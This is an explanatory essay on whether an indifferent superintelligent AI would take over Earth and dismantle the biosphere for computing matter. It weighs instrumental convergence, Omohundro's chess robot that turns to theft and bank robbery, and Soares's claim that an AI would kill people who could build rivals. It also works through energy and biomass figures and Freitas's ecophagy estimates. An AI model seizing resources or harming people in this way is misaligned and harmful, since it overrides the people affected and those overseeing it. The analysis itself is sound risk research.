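# Would It Be Rational for an AI to Convert the Biosphere into Computing Matter?

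## What does the scenario claim, and what would make it rational?

The conversion of the biosphere into computing matter is a scenario from writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In this scenario, a machine intelligence far more capable than people gains control of the Earth. It takes apart the biosphere (all living things on Earth, including people) because their atoms or chemical energy would serve its goals better in another form. Computing matter is matter arranged to do as much computation as possible for its mass or energy supply.

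The AI in this scenario is indifferent rather than malicious, meaning that its goals give no weight, for or against, to the survival of living things. Several writers hold that indifference combined with great power would be enough to end life on Earth. Some of their critics accept the indifference but dispute the economics. They argue that a machine that can mine asteroids would have as little reason to harvest a rainforest as people have to hunt dolphins for their brains.

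### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is one sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It reached print in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where the AI neither hates nor loves the reader, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else." People usually quote a slightly different wording, beginning "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," from the draft chapter that Yudkowsky (2007) put online. A draft was circulating on mailing lists by June 2006, when Bill Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied to Yudkowsky's request for corrections.

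The sentence's context matters more than its wording. Yudkowsky had just supposed that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, and that it could rearrange the whole solar system unopposed. Such an AI could take a person apart with almost no effort. To apply the sentence to an AI with bulldozers and power stations, someone would have to recalculate the effort required. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a machine would do something because it could, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, so the argument still has to explain the AI's motive.

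The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend, among other things, to gather resources, unless their makers counteract these tendencies. In a 2008 conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power improves its play, money buys books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against theft, so breaking into computers and robbing banks become sensible steps. The robot also has reason to go into space, because most resources lie off the Earth.

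The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim "instrumental convergence." In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he sets out the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but file them because not filing would interfere with many other things they want to do. Similarly, an AI "wants" atoms only in the sense that plans that include getting them serve its goals better.

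Bostrom thought that an AI would not stop at a modest amount of resources, even if it had no rivals and no one to impress. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any goal, because the AI can turn them into faster hardware for itself, backups, defences or simulated worlds. Getting more of them also takes little effort once a space probe can copy itself, because a single successful launch is then enough to acquire a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI whose goal concerned only one planet could use resources from elsewhere to calculate how best to run that planet and to guard it. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on checking forever that it had made 32, so long as it had nothing more useful to do.

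Bostrom also named exceptions. An agent may do better to leave resources where they are if it has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or if its rivals already hold everything within reach. He wrote that people might be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources.

Some critics reject instrumental convergence outright. But even if it is entirely correct, it implies only that an AI would gather matter and energy in general, and living things are a very small and rather awkward source of both. Concluding that an AI would use the biosphere in particular takes a further step, and most of the real disagreement is about that step.

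### Computing matter

Most accounts trace the name computronium to Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, who worked around 1990 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on programmable matter, a bulk material of tiny identical processors that a user could set to imitate other physical systems. Futurists later used the word to mean the best computer that physics allows anyone to make from a given piece of matter. The idea of turning a planet into one has a separate origin. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers. Captured matter is likely to be used for computing because more computing helps with so many goals. But the best computer could be the one that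 does the most with a given mass or with a given amount of energy, and the choice affects how an AI would use living things. An AI that is short of energy has more use for a forest as fuel than as building material.

### Rational does not mean good

Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Bostrom describes it as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and distinguishes it from any richer sense of "rationality". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man will therefore accept agony on a future Tuesday to avoid a twinge on a Wednesday. Perhaps that is irrational in some deep sense, but he may still plan flawlessly. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that an agent's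 intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a superintelligent machine must by definition be better than people at ethical reasoning, so it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If it considered giving up paperclips to preserve ecosystems, it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and switching would nearly always score worse. Häggström concedes that moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's goals are, leaves part of this question unsettled.

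His reply seems right for an AI with one fixed goal, which is the kind the scenario assumes. It also shows that calling an action "rational" is little praise. If conversion would serve that goal, we can expect such an AI to do it, but that doesn't justify the conversion. Whether it is wise to have such a goal is a separate question, and calculating what conversion would gain doesn't answer it.

### When conversion pays

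An AI that chooses well by its own lights converts a living thing when:

**gain from the matter and energy > cost of extraction + value of leaving the thing intact + best alternative use of the scarce equipment and time**

Costs and values are measured in units of the AI's own goal, such as paperclips, chess wins or decimals of pi. The cost of extraction includes everything used up in collecting, hauling, drying and sorting the material, and in overcoming resistance. Leaving something intact can have positive value if the AI can trade with it or learn from it. It can also have negative value. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them.

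The last term is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up when it puts a scarce resource to one use. For example, a woman owns an old shed made of 20 planks. Ten are worth $10 each to her for finishing a fence, and the other ten are worth $2 each as firewood, for a total of $120. Demolishing the shed would cost her $30 in saw blades and fuel, and she would lose the $20 it is worth to her as a place for bicycles. On a free Saturday, she would gain $70 by demolishing it. If she could work a shift that day for $200, the total cost would be $250, more than the planks are worth, so she would keep the shed.

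Now suppose a neighbour offers to do the demolition for $50. Her Saturday is then free for the shift, so she earns her $200 and makes another $20 on the planks. The shift is still worth far more than the shed, but that is no longer a reason to leave the shed alone.

Marginal gain is what one more unit of a resource adds to what the agent already has. The woman's tenth plank adds $10 and her eleventh adds $2. If she already had timber for the fence, all 20 planks would be firewood, the shed would yield $40 against costs of $50, and she would leave it standing even on a day when she had nothing else to do. Plentiful wood elsewhere can save the shed only by taking up her scarce time or by making more wood nearly worthless to her. Anyone who argues that the size of the Sun protects the biosphere needs to show that one of these conditions holds for the AI.

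Leaving a resource alone has an opportunity cost, and so does collecting it. In a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered, Yudkowsky restated his sentence about atoms in terms of the first cost, saying that a paperclip maximiser that leaves a person alive forgoes the paperclips it could have made from them. But a maximiser that sends robots to fetch the person also forgoes whatever else the robots could have done. An AI in control of the Earth might carry out an industrial expansion, a fast growth of machines, power plants and factories. This second loss would be larger early in the expansion, when every robot has urgent work, than later, when there may be robots to spare. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a well-run system shifts resources to wherever the next unit adds most, until the last unit adds the same everywhere. It therefore turns to poor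 sites once rich ones no longer yield more than the poor ones would.

### The rule in a formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of this kind of choice. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of the regions' scores. If a region's score is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region, and its only reason to act there is to get resources for use in other regions. The model also includes "cheap lunches", which are courses of action in a region that return all the resources they use and produce more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. The model accounts for opportunity cost by limiting a cheap lunch to resources that the agent's plans for other regions leave idle.

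Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without taking anything from the region. If a cheap lunch there would provide the resources for a plan that scores above *u*, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region's condition. Let Δ be the largest difference that this condition can make to its score. The agent still takes resources from the region if the plan scores more than *u* + Δ. A small concern therefore protects the region only when it outweighs what the agent would gain by using the resources.

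In the paper's toy example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which permanently spoils it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores points for 1s, except those in the region where people live. If the other regions start with enough 0s to convert, every optimal strategy burns all the digits in the human region, or all but one. If two were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in another region.

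This result follows from the model's assumptions, which may not hold for the real biosphere. In the toy universe, burning a digit takes no resources. The agent can work in every region at once, and it can take as long as it likes because only the final state counts. If the agent is also indifferent, every term in the rule that counts against conversion is zero, so conversion has to come out ahead. The two researchers call the model simple and say the theorems are not mathematically difficult. They also argue that conversion would be rational for the real biosphere, but that argument depends on figures for energy and for the terms that count against conversion, which the theorems do not contain.

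### Atoms, energy and side effects

Soares's post gives several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone. People often discuss three of them as a single claim, but each needs different evidence.

One possible reason is that the AI would want the atoms. Living things contain carbon, nitrogen and other elements, but so do rock, air and seawater. If the AI can get the same elements more easily from those sources, and in larger amounts than it can use, it gains nothing by taking the carbon in a person's body.

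Another reason is that the AI would want the energy. Wood and fat burn, and Soares's test is whether the biosphere holds more energy than the AI would use to extract it. The extra energy would let the AI launch probes sooner, and probes that leave earlier reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. But an AI can burn the biosphere only once, so the value of that energy depends heavily on what other power the AI has at the time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, accepted that burning the biosphere would speed development slightly, but called the effect a rounding error next to the gain from building industry as fast as possible.

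The remaining claim is that living things would die as a side effect, whether or not the AI had any use for them. Proving that flesh makes poor building material and poor fuel would not refute this claim. Soares's example is a Dyson sphere or swarm, a shell or cloud of collectors around the Sun that would capture most of its light and cause the Earth to freeze. Christiano found it more plausible, and more important, that the by-products of rapid industry would wreck the climate first.

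The rule still applies to side effects, but here the equipment and time go to protecting living things, by letting some sunlight through, keeping the air breathable and perhaps building more slowly. Keeping them alive would take a share of the AI's eventual resources. A strictly indifferent AI with no use for living things would refuse to give up even a minute share. Christiano thought the share so small that the slightest preference about people, for or against, would decide the matter, and he complained that Soares's post had left that preference out.

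## What does the biosphere contain, and what would taking it apart cost?

Biologists have fairly good estimates of how much matter and energy living things contain. Estimates of what it would take to extract them are far less certain, because the fastest proposed methods need machines that nobody has built.

### The inventory

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) gives the fullest count, using hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every kingdom of life. The total is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. The paper counts only carbon because an organism's total weight varies with its water content.

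| Group | Carbon, billion tonnes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 82% |
| Bacteria | 70 | 13% |
| Fungi | 12 | 2% |
| Archaea (single-celled, similar to bacteria) | 7 | 1% |
| Protists (other, mostly single-celled life) | 4 | 0.7% |
| Animals, including people | 2 | 0.4% |
| People alone | 0.06 | 0.01% |

An AI that harvested the biosphere would mostly be harvesting wood. Stems and trunks hold about 70% of plant carbon, nearly all of it on land. The oceans cover 71% of the planet but contain only about 6 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. Much of the rest is hard to reach, since roots account for 130 billion tonnes and microbes deep underground or beneath the seafloor make up about 15% of all life. Livestock outweigh people by nearly two to one, and people outweigh wild mammals by more than eight to one, but all three are a tiny share of the total.

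Bar-On and colleagues think their total could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. They are confident in their plant estimate to within about 20%, but bacteria could be ten times more or less abundant than they estimate. Later the same year, in *Life Deep Underground Is Twice the Volume of the Oceans*, Wilke reported that the Deep Carbon Observatory, an international research programme, had a lower estimate for deep life of 15 to 23 billion tonnes of carbon. Using that figure would lower the census total to about 490 billion tonnes, which makes little difference here. Recent work such as *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* still uses 550 billion.

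Most discussions of conversion rely on an older estimate that life contains 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon, twice the modern figure. It comes from Robert Freitas's 2000 paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which is still the most detailed study of how quickly machines could consume the biosphere. Freitas was examining the "grey goo" problem, a fear the engineer Eric Drexler raised in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might escape and eat every living thing. Freitas called such an event ecophagy. One of the sources he cites for his estimate is a 1994 survey of carbon in forests, so his total may include forest soil as well as trees.

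### Carbon that comes with fuel

Life holds a very small share of the Earth's carbon. Science News' *Here's where Earth stores its carbon* puts 43,500 billion tonnes in the air, in the oceans and on land, and about 1.8 billion billion tonnes in the crust and mantle. Living things hold a little over 1% of the first amount, which is equal to about three ten-millionths of the second. Freitas's table better shows where else a machine could get carbon.

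| Where the carbon is | Freitas's figure, billion tonnes | Does it burn? |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 1,100 (550 in the later census) | Yes |
| Air | 520 | No, apart from a trace of methane |
| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 38,000 | No |
| Methane in and under the seabed | 10,000 to 20,000 | Yes |
| Oil | 100 to 300 | Yes |
| Coal, including undiscovered deposits | 10,000 to 20,000 | Yes |
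| Carbonates and other rock in the crust | About 10 million | No |

The last column shows why Freitas worried more about forests than mountains. Ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. He calculated that its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the machines he considered would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. Carbon is also scarce in rock, at 320 parts per million by weight, compared with about 230,000 in living tissue. Freitas wrote that biomass would be "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy" for such machines.

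He also called biomass almost unique in supplying both. His table doesn't quite support this, since coal and seabed methane also supply both, in larger amounts. Biomass differs from them in lying on the surface, in contact with the oxygen it needs to burn.

Carbon dioxide is carbon that has already burnt, so turning it into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules (MJ) of energy per kilogram of carbon. Dry wood containing a kilogram of carbon releases about 38 MJ when burnt. An AI that could draw carbon dioxide from the sea would have no special need for the atoms in a tree. Using the tree would save it some energy and perhaps make the carbon easier to collect, so for carbon at least, the case for taking the tree rests mainly on energy.

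### The energy sum

Bar-On and colleagues give a simple rule for converting their figures: dry matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it. Freitas gives 19 MJ per kilogram for wood. For the whole biosphere, the sum is:

**550 billion tonnes of carbon × 2 = 1.1 × 10^15 kg of dry matter**

**1.1 × 10^15 kg × 19 MJ per kg ≈ 2 × 10^22 joules**

Freitas's larger carbon figure would give about 4 × 10^22 joules. His paper has 10^23 joules because he multiplied the fresh weight of living things, including their water, by the energy per kilogram of dry wood.

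Separate research supports the lower number. *Human Domination of the Biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) treats the planet's stored biomass and fossil fuels as a battery that people are running down. Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low* reports Schramski's estimate that living things in Roman times contained 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and about 3.5 × 10^22 joules. According to the University of Georgia, where Schramski works, people have since reduced that carbon by almost half, which leaves about 2 × 10^22 joules.

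Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. Freitas compared the energy in the living matter on a square metre of land with the energy in the sunlight falling on it. He estimated 10 kilograms of living matter at 10 MJ per kilogram, or 10^8 joules, against at most 10^7 joules of visible light in an eight-hour day under a clear sky. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gave the same ratio of about ten to one, though he was quoting from memory and said he hadn't done the calculation for years. Spreading the census's 470 billion tonnes of carbon in living things on land over the whole land surface gives about 1.2 × 10^8 joules per square metre, close to Freitas's estimate.

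Freitas puts the sunlight reaching the whole Earth at 1.75 × 10^17 watts, so the biosphere's 2 × 10^22 joules amounts to about a day and a half of it. This is less than the earlier figure of about ten days, partly because it includes the oceans, which catch most of the sunlight but hold about 1% of the life. The rest of the difference comes from counting more sunlight per square metre. Clamons (2025), in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, gives an average of 340 watts per square metre before the air absorbs or reflects any. Over a full day and night that comes to 3 × 10^7 joules per square metre, three times what Freitas allowed for a working day on the ground.

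The energy stored in the biosphere is negligible compared with the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the Earth's share of the Sun's light as 4.5 parts in 10 billion, which implies that the Sun emits about 3.9 × 10^26 watts. At that rate, the Sun takes about a twenty-thousandth of a second to produce as much energy as the biosphere contains.

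All three comparisons are correct, but they apply at different stages of an AI's expansion. Suppose it has covered 1% of the land with solar panels that turn 20% of the light into electricity, and could also burn biomass in power stations that turn a third of the heat into electricity. Even with a clear sky every day, the panels would need more than six years to match what the biosphere could supply. If the AI had collectors all around the Sun, the same fuel would add a negligible amount. The marginal gain from burning the biosphere therefore falls from large to almost nothing as industry expands. People would contribute very little at any stage, since all human bodies together contain less energy than the sunlight that reaches the Earth in half a minute.

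### What conversion would cost

Freitas assumed machines roughly the size of the smallest living cells, with at least 70 million atoms each, that build copies of themselves mainly from diamond-like forms of carbon. If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing slowed the process, they would use up all the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. He then looked for things that would slow them down.

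Distance would not slow the conversion much. Machines drifting on the wind would take about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones. Burning the whole biosphere would use about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, so oxygen wouldn't run short. Plants could regrow fast enough to replace the losses only if the conversion were very slow, with the limit somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass a year.

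Scarce elements are a more serious obstacle. The designs Freitas studied need eight elements, and living tissue contains them in the wrong proportions. Sulphur makes up 4% to 8% of the machines by weight but only 0.2% of a human body, so a machine might have to process up to 41 times as much material to collect enough. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also run short, though Freitas thought better designs would need less of them. Some designs are more than half silicon, which is nearly absent from the body but makes up 28% of the Earth's crust. An AI that wanted computing matter made mostly of silicon would have to mine rock even if it also took the biosphere apart.

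The energy needed for construction is the hardest limit to get around. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building diamond-like material by straightforward methods would waste about 100 MJ per kilogram of product. If a kilogram of carbon in biomass yields 38 MJ when burned, and a kilogram of nearly pure carbon machinery takes 100 MJ to build, an AI would have to burn almost three-quarters of the carbon to turn the rest into machines. At 10 MJ per kilogram, it would have to burn only about a fifth. Freitas also noted that chemical energy alone might not be enough to complete the conversion, because diamond stores more energy than biomass does.

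All that wasted energy becomes heat. Freitas used this to derive his best-known result, that a conversion slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. In his model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, an Earth 4°C warmer gives off about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun. Machines that produced heat faster than that would warm the Earth by more than 4°C.

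The 20-month estimate is probably too high, even on Freitas's own assumptions. He counted 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, water included, rather than only for every kilogram of finished machine. The total is 5 × 10^23 joules, which is five times his own figure for the chemical energy in the biosphere and about 25 times the figure worked out above. Machines powered by biomass alone could not release more energy than the biomass contained. They could get more from sunlight, but most of that light would have warmed the ground anyway, so using it would add little heat. If the extra heat is no more than the 2 × 10^22 joules that living things contain, the Earth could shed it in about three and a half weeks without warming by more than 4°C.

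Freitas chose the 4°C limit because he thought that people watching the climate would notice a change of that size at once, not because it is a physical limit. Most of his paper is about catching the machines in time to stop them. An AI already in control of the Earth would have nobody to hide from, so it would only need to stay below the temperature at which the process broke down. Freitas suggested the boiling point of water as one such limit, since many of the chemical reactions he considered need liquid water. Even with his high figure for waste heat, the last and largest doubling of the machines could then take as little as about 12 days.

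### Machines that would not need to eat anything alive

Toward the end of his paper, Freitas considers machines that grow on nonliving matter. He meant these cases as indirect threats to life, but they also suggest what the biosphere would be worth to an AI with this technology.

In the first case, "grey plankton" grow on the seabed from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. The supply of carbon is more than ten times what life holds, but combining the two gases releases only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, about a seventy-fifth of what the carbon in wood provides. "Grey dust" floats in the air, runs on sunlight and builds itself from carbon dioxide, nitrogen, oxygen and water vapour. Its growth would level off after it had used about 0.2% of the carbon in the air, because by then the machines would be blocking one another's light. "Grey lichens" spread over bare rock and build themselves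 from silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen. With sunlight from the whole land surface, and at 100 MJ per kilogram, Freitas calculated that they would need about 2.6 years to match the weight of the biosphere. (His fourth case is about machines meant to destroy life, which have no use for it as a resource.)

The lichens are a useful comparison because they have plenty of material and are short only of power. In Freitas's calculation, they collect about 6 × 10^15 watts. At that rate, they would take around 40 days to gather as much energy as the whole biosphere contains. Consuming the biosphere for energy would therefore save about six weeks for an AI that could cover the continents with working machinery. It would save much more time at the beginning, while most of the land still had no machines. The alternatives would also be unsafe for living things, which would lose their sunlight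 in at least two of the three cases.

### Could anyone build such machines?

The programmer Hal Finney quickly replied to Freitas's paper on a futurist mailing list. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he praised Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but attacked the conclusion that the world would have plenty of warning. Finney argued that the 20-month case makes sense only if the machines are trying to eat the whole biosphere unnoticed, which he called absurd.

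Finney also thought that 100 MJ per kilogram was much too high an estimate of the machines' energy use. Drexler had offered it for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, but designers of machines that needed to stay cool would try to save it. Drexler had also suggested that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. When Finney applied a middle figure of 10 MJ to Freitas's faster case, in which the Earth's average temperature reaches 27°C, the time fell from seven months to about three weeks.

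Finney also noticed a mismatch between the attackers and the defences. Freitas had imagined some 10^21 guardian machines inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney wrote that people who could build those would be far more advanced than the designers of attackers that "can't manage to operate even as efficiently as green plants." He was referring to Freitas's estimate that the biosphere uses 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon it captures. This benchmark is doubtful because each kilogram of captured carbon also stores 38 MJ, so the figure may measure the energy plants store rather than the energy they waste.

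Robert Bradbury (2000) replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He had reviewed drafts of the paper, and he agreed that the 20-month case was not a realistic scenario but said it was meant to set limits. He did not change his view on efficiency. Machines can waste less energy if each step is nearly reversible, but reversible steps are slow, and he knew of no evidence that anything could be both fast and efficient. Evolution has had billions of years to improve living cells, so he expected early machines to be less efficient.

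Bradbury's objection matters more for an AI than Finney's point about stealth, because an AI in control might not care about being detected but would still have to trade speed against waste. Nobody has settled how severe that trade-off is. Part of Finney's case still holds. If the chemical energy of the biomass limits how much extra heat the machines can release, conversion could take weeks even at 100 MJ per kilogram, though it would leave most of the carbon in the air.

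In 2000 the argument was entirely about hypothetical machines. Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has begun to build structures a few atoms at a time, and Freitas is a co-author of its research. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms. They stood specially made molecules on a surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms, and lowered a flat silicon chip onto one of them. When they pulled the chip away, the pair usually stayed on it, in the chosen spot. Single placements worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The hardest step they measured, lengthening a carbon chain next to another chain, worked 84% of the time. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

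A second team at the company, with many of the same members, worked on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) got the result they wanted only 40% to 60% of the time with the same kind of molecule, which limited them to about five steps in a row. They then replaced a germanium atom in the molecule with carbon to make it better at removing atoms. The new version pulled a silicon atom off the surface in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

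These advances show that people can build with carbon by pushing atoms into place, but they are still a very long way from a machine that can consume biomass. Freitas's smallest machine has 70 million atoms. At 93% per step, even a run of nine placements succeeds only about half the time unless someone corrects the mistakes. Cowie and colleagues worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and moved to a fresh molecule for each placement. A biomass-consuming machine would have to work in warm, wet, dirty surroundings on thousands of kinds of molecule, and then copy itself.

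Bacteria and fungi are the best evidence that something can eat biomass and multiply. They do so everywhere, and Freitas notes that the fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes. But each species digests only certain foods under certain conditions, and as Bradbury pointed out, none has taken over the world. An AI could try to engineer better organisms, or it might get replicating machines to work, which people have not done. The physics in Freitas's paper doesn't rule that out. But the claim that an AI would quickly convert the biosphere this way assumes an invention that no one has made, and the only reason to expect that invention is the AI's intelligence.

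### An AI with ordinary industry

Without such machines, an AI would have to use saws, trucks and power stations, or robots that do the same jobs. It would hardly be worth digging up every root or drilling for microbes in deep rock, so much of the biosphere would be out of reach. The biomass above ground contains about 320 billion tonnes of carbon. Clamons reports an estimate that all the crops, wood and grazing land that people manage take up about 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year. An industry that handled that much each year would need 40 years to clear the biomass now above ground, not counting regrowth.

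Burning it all in power stations, again at one-third efficiency, would meet the world's present demand for electricity for about 35 years, minus the energy used to cut, haul and dry it. Fossil fuels would be easier for the AI to use. The carbon table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness" and Relevance to "Fossil C"?* lists 941 billion tonnes in coal, oil and gas, nearly three times the amount in living things above ground. These fuels lie in concentrated deposits, with mines, wells and pipelines already in place. Wood might still be worth burning where it was nearby and other fuel was scarce, much as people burn it now.

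Solar power weakens the case further. The plants above an average square metre of land would yield about 27 MJ of electricity, and only once. A solar panel on the same spot could produce up to 2 MJ on a clear day, so it would produce more than the plants in about two weeks, or perhaps a few months in dense forest. Replanting for fuel would make no sense either, because solar panels are about 100 times as efficient as biomass at producing useful work, according to Casey Handmer, an expert reviewer of Clamons's article.

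Chip factories don't need forests either. The very pure silicon they use comes from quartz, and smelters extract it by using carbon to remove the oxygen. Some smelters get that carbon from charcoal or wood chips, but coal works too. An AI limited to this kind of industry might still cut down a great deal of forest, but usually to use the land.

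## Would the same matter compute better than it does alive?

An AI that wanted to turn living things into more efficient computing matter could aim for the most operations per second from each kilogram, or for the most operations from each joule. (A watt is a joule per second, so operations per joule and operations per second per watt are the same thing.)

Getting the most computation from each kilogram conflicts with getting the most from each joule. Raising a chip's voltage can make it run faster, so each kilogram does more work. But the energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so each operation also uses more energy. A slower, cooler machine does more computation per joule but less per kilogram. An AI with plenty of power and little material would therefore build different computers from one in the opposite position, and the two could disagree about which of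 two materials was more efficient.

### Two limits from physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release some heat. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Physics doesn't allow the lost information to vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

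**E = kT ln 2**

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree), T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a single joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Strictly, this limit applies to erasing information, not to computing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so need not release any heat. A real machine would still have to erase its errors. The formula also leaves out practical details such as what to build the computer from and how fast it would run. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware."

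The other well-known limit is on speed. A physical system with energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer. He counted all the energy in its mass, which by E = mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules, and got about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

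To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Squeezed into a litre, it would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out. He estimated 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram that stays ordinary matter and stores about one bit on each atomic nucleus. Nobody can build that either, and moving 10^23 bits in or out through a single channel carrying a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

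Lloyd's upper limit is the same for a kilogram of oak as for a kilogram of granite. An AI that could get anywhere near it would care about mass, and the biosphere's dry matter is only about a five-billionth of the mass of the Earth. (The Sun has far more mass than all the planets together.)

### A brain and a chip

The brain is the part of the biosphere that most obviously computes. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance in floating point operations (simple sums and multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s. He found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21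 at under 10%. These figures estimate what a computer would need to do the brain's work, not how many operations neurons perform, and Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus.

NVIDIA's Rubin is one of the leading AI chips of 2026. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them, which is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The chip computes faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, which makes its arithmetic less precise.

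| | Operations per second | Watts | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 20 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain, at 10^15 | 10^15 | 20 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, high end of the range | 10^17 | 20 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Rubin, 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10^15 | 2,500 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, 4-bit numbers | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,500 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it does about four times as much computation per joule as the chip does with 4-bit numbers, and about 30 times as much as the chip does with 16-bit numbers. At the low end of the range, the chip does more per joule than the brain with either kind of number. At the high end, the brain does hundreds or thousands of times as much as the chip.

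Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that the brain performs roughly 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule as chips do. His range for the brain starts at 10^15, and he assumes that chips in real use manage only about 10^12 operations per joule because moving data and cooling take so much energy. *More than MACs* (2025) finds a smaller gap. It counts each signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one operation, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in its survey fell below that range, but the Rubin falls within it at its 4-bit speed.

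The number of operations a system performs doesn't measure how much it learns from them. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, about as much as a Rubin GPU and its share of the data centre use in three months.

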